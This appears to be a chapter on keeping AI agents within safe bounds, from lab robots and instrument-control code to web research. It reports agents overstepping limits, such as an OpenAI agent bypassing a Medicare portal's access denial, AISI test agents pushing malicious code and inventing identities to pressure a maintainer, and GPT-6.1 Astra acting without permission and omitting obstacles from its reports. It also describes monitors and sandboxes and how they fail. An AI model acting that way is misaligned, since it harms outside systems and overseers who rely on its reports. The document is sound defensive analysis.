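The plain coding agent avoided the obstacle more often than the models that output movements directly, but it completed the task without a collision in only 18.8% of runs. Although the prompt prohibited touching the obstacle and the agent mentioned it in its reasoning, the agent often took the shortest route through it, partly because it reused movements it had stored from scenes without obstacles.

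SafeHarness enforces the rule in separate software instead of in the prompt. The model proposes a route, and the software rejects it if the gripper or the object it holds would pass within 12 centimetres of the obstacle, or less than 5 centimetres above it. The model must then propose another. Xu and colleagues put these checks before the movement, while the plan can still be revised freely, because a movement can't be undone. If the arm gets stuck, it stops and the model plans again from there. A second component chooses the side from which the gripper approaches. With both components, the agent completed the task without a collision in 78.1% of runs.

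In 40 trials on a real robot arm using GPT-5.5, SafeHarness raised the share of completed tasks from 27.5% to 65.0% and the share of trials without a collision from 45.0% to 82.5%. With SafeHarness, the arm still hit something in 7 of the 40 trials. The obstacles also stood still, whereas a person might reach across the table after the software has approved the route.

### Laboratory code from Coscientist to trapped ions

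Laboratory agents face similar problems when they handle instruments instead of cups. An early example is Coscientist, which Boiko and colleagues presented in 2023. According to *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025), a review of the field, Coscientist's language model planned the work, chose tools, and used code, web searches and technical documentation to operate automated laboratory equipment. The system carried out several chemistry tasks, and in one it used the results of each experiment to choose the conditions for the next.

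According to *The Evolving Role of Programming and LLMs* (2025), code for laboratory equipment can go wrong because of a misunderstood request, a bug in the generated code or a bug in a third-party software package. The paper warns that harmful code could damage the instrument or the computer.

*A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that addresses this risk. The researchers connected an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 to a trapped-ion experiment at Duke University. In such an experiment, electric fields hold charged atoms or molecules in place while lasers cool and measure them. The equipment needs constant recalibration, which usually takes up a physicist's time.

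This agent wrote the control programs itself, whereas earlier automated systems mostly adjusted the settings of procedures that people had programmed. It built a full set of calibration routines and, with some guidance from an operator, used a second instrument to cancel magnetic interference from the mains supply. It was weakest at recognising when it had to look at a problem differently, which resembles the poor judgement that Kirgis and colleagues found in agents doing AI research.

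The agent sends each program to a safety filter, which first searches the code for commands that could affect the computer itself. The filter then runs the program in a simulation of the hardware and records every operation, such as a change of voltage or laser frequency. If an operation exceeds the limit for that device, the filter blocks the program. If the program uses a device that has no set limits, an operator has to decide whether to allow it. An approved program receives a token that is valid only for that request, so the agent can't change the code after approval.

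### Tang and colleagues' map of the risks

The filter assumes that the agent makes mistakes or reads misleading text, not that its user wants to cause harm. Tang, Jin and colleagues (2024) take a wider view in *Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy*, a position paper with the later title *Risks of AI Scientists*. They classify the risks of scientific agents in three ways:

| Basis | Categories |
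|---|---|
| The user's intent | Harmful, either openly or through a series of innocent-looking requests; or harmless, with unintended consequences |
| The scientific field | Chemical, biological, radiological, physical, informational, emerging technology |
| The effect on the surroundings | Natural environment, human health, society and the economy |

If a laboratory robot knocks a bottle of solvent onto a technician, the harm is unintended, physical in origin and a danger to health. It is also chemical, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. The classification is still useful because different causes need different safeguards. A temperature limit protects a heater from a programming error, but it can't detect a user with a harmful purpose who stays below the limit.

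One proposal includes three kinds of safeguard. Human regulation means training and licensing users, and auditing how they use the agent. Agent alignment means improving the model's ability to recognise risks and act as people intend. Agent regulation means restricting which tools the agent can use and paying attention to how it interprets feedback from its surroundings.

The proposal doesn't measure how well any of these safeguards work. The results from Xu and colleagues suggest that the second safeguard isn't enough alone, since their agent recognised the obstacle and still hit it. Only the first deals directly with who is using the equipment and why. That matters even when the agent doesn't plan in code, because a person could misuse fixed tools that control the same instruments.

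Planning in code affects the risk of accidents more, and developers guard against them mainly with simulation, hardware limits, tested instrument functions and a person who approves each run.

### What a simulation leaves out

A simulation can catch a wrong unit or a missing step before anything moves. But the simulation at Duke checks only the commands the program would send. It doesn't model how the atoms respond to the lasers, so it can't show whether the experiment makes sense.

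It also has to invent the measurements. Suppose a program contains these lines:

```python
if count_photons() > 10:
    set_laser_power(new_power)
```

The simulated detector always returns zero photons, so the simulation never reaches the second line and can't check the new power. The filter rejects programs that obviously branch on a measurement, but it may miss the same logic in a less direct form. Simulating every path soon becomes impractical, because a program with 20 measurements that each lead to one of two branches has up to 2²⁰ paths, or more than a million.

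This restriction mattered little for the calibration work, in which the program fixes all its operations before taking a measurement. It would rule out the cup program, which has to respond to the pressure sensor. A developer could deliberately simulate a slip, but only if they had anticipated it.

Simulated objects also behave differently from real ones, and a model can unexpectedly do better with the real ones. The small model that Fu and colleagues trained stacked cubes in 44% of simulated trials and 76% of real ones. Lyu and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether their own results carry over to physical robots.

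### Limits that the code can't change

A power supply can have a current limit, and a robot can work behind a fence with a switch that cuts the power when someone opens the gate. These safeguards work even if the simulation was wrong.

Wang, Qi and colleagues place the strictest limits on the agent's use of their most hazardous equipment. The filter always blocks programs that operate the valve and high-voltage line of a gas supply. The oven that produces atoms for the trap isn't connected to the agent, so no program can switch it on. The drawback is that a person has to operate both the gas supply and the oven.

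The limits on the other devices are weaker because they are software settings that an operator has to maintain. The filter stores approved programs and doesn't simulate identical ones again. If the operator later lowers a voltage limit, a program approved earlier can still run at the higher voltage until the operator cancels its approval. In the first version, the researchers also kept a separate route to the equipment that bypassed the filter, a gap similar to the one in the older part of Railway's API.

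Limits on individual devices can also miss dangerous combinations. A laboratory might allow a program to heat a water bath to 80°C and to close the valve that refills it. If the program closes the valve and leaves the heater on overnight, the bath may run dry. An engineer can add a switch that turns off the heater when the water is low, but has to foresee the problem first. A robot arm too slow and weak to injure anyone can still push a flask off the bench.

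### Tested functions and a person's release

A laboratory can give the model functions that engineers have tested on the actual instrument, instead of direct control over voltages or joint angles. A function called `heat_bath` could check the water level, raise the temperature gradually and switch off the heater if the sensor stops responding. The model would still write the program that determines when to call it.

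*Autonomous adaptive spectral analysis with an LLM agent for self-driving laboratories* (2026) applies this idea to measurements. A fixed procedure calculated a property of thin films from 203 spectra, which record how much light of each wavelength passes through a film. It returned a value for 183 spectra and failed on 20. The agent could accept a result, adjust a few settings within set bounds or return no value. It accepted all 183 results, obtained values for 16 of the failures and returned no value for the other four. An agent free to write any analysis might have produced values for those four too, and nobody would have known that they were unreliable.

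Tested functions limit what the agent can do, as the experiments by Fu and colleagues also show, so they help least when an experiment needs something new. Even a correct function can't detect that the model has chosen the wrong sample. If the program heats tube 4 when the scientist meant tube 14, every check inside `heat_bath` passes.

A person who approves each run may catch that mistake. At Duke, an operator has to approve sensitive operations, mainly those that could cause irreversible damage. One approval can cover several runs, which saves time but means that the operator may not look at the equipment before each one. Approval fatigue is a problem here, as it is for refunds. The room can also change after the operator approves a program, since a colleague may walk up to the robot a minute later. Approval therefore can't replace the fence or an emergency stop button within reach.

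### When the procedure is already known

Much laboratory work repeats one procedure with different settings. Flex-Cat, a platform mentioned in the same review as Coscientist, ran 680 chemistry experiments and used Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method, to choose which settings to try next. According to the review, researchers should compare language-model agents with strong systems of this kind, not just test whether a model can operate a robot.

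Such a system is usually the better choice if only the temperature and the quantities change, just as a fixed workflow is for expense claims. The same applies to a factory robot that moves identical cups all day. An agent that plans in code is more useful when the work changes often, as with a new instrument, an unusual failure or a table where the objects are never in the same place.

How much freedom the agent should have depends on how much harm it could do. If it is handling plastic cups behind a fence, it can write its own movements and try again when it drops one. If it is handling an irreplaceable sample, it should rehearse on a substitute first, use only tested functions for the real run, and stop and wait for a person at the first unexpected reading. Where people work within the robot's reach, a safety system must protect them by stopping the arm regardless of what the program does.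 If the laboratory has no such system, the agent shouldn't control the robot.

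## Open-ended tasks on the live internet

An agent with an internet connection can reach any server that answers its requests, including servers its user has never heard of. It often has to work out for itself which of them it may use.

An agent's scope is the actions it may take and the systems it may use for a task. For a question about a spreadsheet, the scope can be one copy of one file. For refunds, it can be a customer list and a payment function with a limit. Requests such as "find out" or "get this done" describe a result but leave the scope open. There may be many ways to get that result, and some of them are dishonest or illegal.

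### What a request leaves unsaid

Suppose Tom, who works for a library charity, asks an agent to find how much each of the 15 councils in his region spends on libraries per resident. Thirteen councils publish the figure, one keeps it on a staff-only page, and one hasn't published it.

Tom would be happy with 13 figures and a note about the other two. But the agent could try to get the missing figures by guessing a password for the staff page, filing a formal information request in Tom's name, or writing to a council's finance office while posing as an auditor. Any of these might work, and Tom's request doesn't rule them out. A new employee would know not to do them from a general knowledge of the law, office customs and what gets people fired, but an agent has to infer the same limits from its training, the developer's instructions and what it encounters during the task.

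The responses an agent gets on the live internet can be ambiguous. When an agent repairs software, an error message usually means that it should change something and try again, and an agent that gave up at the first error would be useless. When a council's server refuses a request, the agent receives similar text, but the refusal could mean either that it mistyped an address or that it should stop.

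The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), a government agency for intelligence and cyber security, describes an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list. The removal achieved what the user had asked for, but the user hadn't approved it and the agent couldn't reverse it. ASD lists ambiguous instructions and poorly enforced boundaries among the causes of such behaviour, and advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

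### Listing what is forbidden or what is allowed

Tom's charity could try to settle the scope in advance. One way is to list what the agent must not do, such as logging in, sending email or spending money. Another is to list what it may do, which here is to read public pages on the websites of the 15 councils and the national statistics office. The lists have different effects:

| What the agent tries | With the list of forbidden actions | With the list of allowed actions |
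|---|---|---|
| Read a published budget | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| Email a council while posing as an auditor | Blocked | Blocked |
| File an information request through a web form | Goes ahead | Blocked |
| Open a test copy of a council's finance system that staff left unprotected | Goes ahead | Blocked |
| Read a newspaper article that gives a missing figure | Goes ahead | Blocked |

The charity could add web forms and test systems to the first list, but only if somebody thought of them first. The second list blocks both without anyone having to foresee them, but it also blocks the newspaper article, which Tom would have wanted the agent to read.

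For network connections, the difference comes down to one word of code:

```python
permitted = host not in forbidden_hosts
permitted = host in allowed_hosts
```

`host` is the server that a program tries to contact. If it is on neither list, the first line permits the connection and the second refuses it. A network allowlist works like the second line. The check has to run outside the agent's own code, usually at the edge of the sandbox, so that a program can't omit it.

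A fixed set of tools limits an agent to the actions those tools provide, but when an agent plans in code, the sandbox has to define which actions are allowed.

### The breach of the Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent with a task much like Tom's opened non-public files on an Australian government server. Researchers use the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, to get aggregate figures. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*, the agent was researching government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, and was supposed to use published statistics.

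In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI says the incident happened during its internal training and evaluation and acknowledges that the access was not authorised. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent first used the portal normally, then bypassed the restriction when the portal denied it certain information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer".

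Emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November show how slowly the news travelled. The dates in this table come mostly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*:

| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, around 4 to 5 a.m. | The agent opens the files |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
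| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| 24 September | The government makes the breach public |

Most reports date the breach to 18 June, because it was still late morning that day in California. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to record the incident and another four to report it. It sent the report to an address meant for tips from the public, where nobody read it for about 36 hours.

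The damage appears to have been small. OpenAI says the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files, and that it found no evidence in its review that the agent accessed patient records. OpenAI also told Services Australia by email that the agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. The agent therefore changed something on a government system, although its task required only reading.

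Documents released in November indicate that the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's website before it turned to Medicare. When the government announced the breach, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had said that the agent's use of that site and two others appeared "entirely normal". TechRadar reports that OpenAI also found agents had retrieved configuration information from a Victorian health reporting system. Another agent, researching wildfires, had worked out details of a parks service's database that were not meant to be public.

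It is unclear from the public accounts whether the Medicare agent acted through code it had written, so the case doesn't show that planning in code caused the breach. A fixed tool that sends any request to any address could have given the agent similar access.

A network allowlist might not have prevented it either. The portal is an obvious source for a question about spending on medicines, so a developer would probably have put it on the list. An allowlist controls which servers an agent can contact, but not what it does there. A fixed tool that could only request the portal's public reports would have been a better safeguard, but someone would have to write one for every such site.

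As with Railway and the PocketOS database, part of the fault lay with the system the agent reached. The portal was old, and the minister responsible has asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected government site. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the investigation will also examine why the government failed to detect the breach.

### What OpenAI told the hearing on 6 October

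OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He called the breach "not super-sophisticated" and the company's response "not good enough", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI hadn't reported it.

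Website owners can't be relied on to notice when an agent exceeds its scope, because they see only a series of requests and don't know what task the agent was given. The company running the agent knows the task, but it needs to check what the agent did.

Checking afterwards is expensive. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, and it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) adds that the review covers tests going back to November 2025.

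Kwon said OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training tests, with an alarm that goes off if they use the internet in an unintended way. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, this allowed the company to tell the government of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. That is much faster than twelve weeks, but the alarm goes off only after the agent has contacted the site.

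Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that his company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of an Australian government website. This suggests such breaches are rare, at least among Anthropic's models, though the search may have missed cases and the finding concerns only one country.

### Nineteen unsanctioned actions in 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published figures from a smaller set of runs. Its *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 evaluation in which agents had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI gave the agents open internet access, mainly so they could download tools, and switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous behaviour.

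AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions by agents on the real internet, across 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained it, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but its monitoring detected the activity only on 28 July, three days after it began.

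The 10 runs make up 8.2% of the total, but that average hides large differences between models. AISI's figures allow a rough breakdown:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 19 |

The runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had created, which made similar behaviour more likely in later runs. The absence of cases among the other models is weak evidence too, since even a true rate of 5% would produce no cases in 44 independent runs about one time in ten.

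These percentages don't apply directly to products in use. The public can't get these models in the configurations AISI tested, and most users don't ask an agent to break into a network. Errors in some of the instructions also led the agent to believe it had to go beyond the intended scope to solve the challenge. AISI warns that this doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents exceeded their scope even when they had what they needed.

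The agents had a goal and an open internet connection, and AISI had not told them to leave people alone either. It was previously unclear whether models with safety training needed such an instruction.

Even if unsanctioned actions were a thousand times rarer in ordinary products than in AISI's test, a service that handled a million tasks a day would still have them in about 82 of those tasks. The thousandfold figure is only an illustration, and AISI says it can't estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

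In 2024, Wang and colleagues described a code-writing agent escaping its sandbox and attacking other systems as a science-fiction scenario. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models (ASD, 2026). The agents in AISI's test didn't have to escape to reach the people they targeted, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access.

### Persistence and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

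One possible remedy is to train models to recognise the limits of a task, and OpenAI has reported progress on this. The Hugging Face incident prompted the company to build a test for *GPT-6 Astra* in which a model faces a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol.

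The company ran these tests itself, and another test pointed the other way. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that AISI found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in a simulation. A model can evidently respect one kind of boundary and cross another, so a score of 0% on one test is weak evidence about situations the test didn't include.

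The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was worse. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 but shelved it in September, after internal tests in which it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which draws on a report in The Wall Street Journal, says the model sometimes continued without asking the user's permission, or used outside services when this could be unsafe. It was also less reliable at explaining what it had done.

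The same model had become less likely to abandon a task before finishing it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it remains difficult to make a model push through obstacles and still keep it within its scope. This is difficult with a request like Tom's because, if training rewards an agent for finding all 15 figures, an agent that stops at the staff page loses points. To reward it for stopping, the training's designers have to decide that the page is out of bounds, and requests like Tom's don't specify that.

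OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026), which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment tests. But the newer models were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they described their work. If Tom's agent does this, he may receive 15 figures and never learn that one came from a staff page. The harness should therefore keep its own record of every address the agent contacts, so that Tom doesn't have to rely on the model's account.

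### Tasks that an allowlist permits and tasks it rules out

These incidents arguably call for only ordinary precautions. Most agents stay within bounds, as they did in 112 of AISI's 122 runs, even though the conditions encouraged them to stray. For many tasks, a developer can also combine a network allowlist with credentials that work only for the operations the task needs. The agent then can't use a system that nobody thought to forbid, even if it infers that the system is in scope.

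This works well when someone can name the sources beforehand. An agent can compare prices at five known suppliers, download exchange rates from a central bank, or check a government site each week for new rules. It also works for Tom's task, if he accepts a gap where the only source is a newspaper. AISI reached a similar conclusion about its own work. It already used detailed network controls in its other evaluations, and now requires staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default.

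The list needs some thought, because a site that provides material may also let visitors act. AISI's agents needed to download tools, so GitHub, which hosts a great deal of free software, would be a natural entry. But GitHub is also where an agent proposed the malicious code. AISI could avoid this problem by keeping copies of the necessary tools on its own server.

The restriction can also fail. Mint reports that on 20 September an OpenAI agent that should have been working offline reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours. An alert should therefore cut the connection automatically, before anyone investigates.

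Allowlists rule out tasks that consist mainly of finding the right sources. If Tom wants to know who is behind an unfamiliar company that has offered to buy a library building, the answer may be in a foreign business register, a court judgment or a local forum. He can't list these sources in advance, because he needs the agent mainly to find them.

For pure research, a compromise is to give the agent a fixed search tool that returns text from stored copies of web pages. The agent can then read widely without contacting the sites, so it can't break into them. It might still read a prompt injection, but it couldn't send anything out if the search tool were its only connection. However, stored copies can be out of date, and they leave out databases that produce figures only on request, so the agent might find a description of the Medicare portal but not the spending figures.

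An agent with narrow credentials also cannot do tasks that require it to discover which accounts it needs. Suppose Tom's father has died, and Tom asks an agent to cancel everything his father subscribed to. Nobody has a list, and each company has its own way of cancelling. An agent with the father's email password could find most of the subscriptions and reset the passwords to those accounts. But the same access would let it cancel the insurance on his empty house or delete the only copies of family photographs.

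Tom can split this task. The agent first searches a copy of the bank statements in an offline sandbox and lists the regular payments. Tom crosses out the insurance and the photo storage, then gives the agent access to the remaining accounts one at a time. This takes him an afternoon instead of a minute. If he doesn't have time to check the list, he shouldn't let the agent cancel anything.
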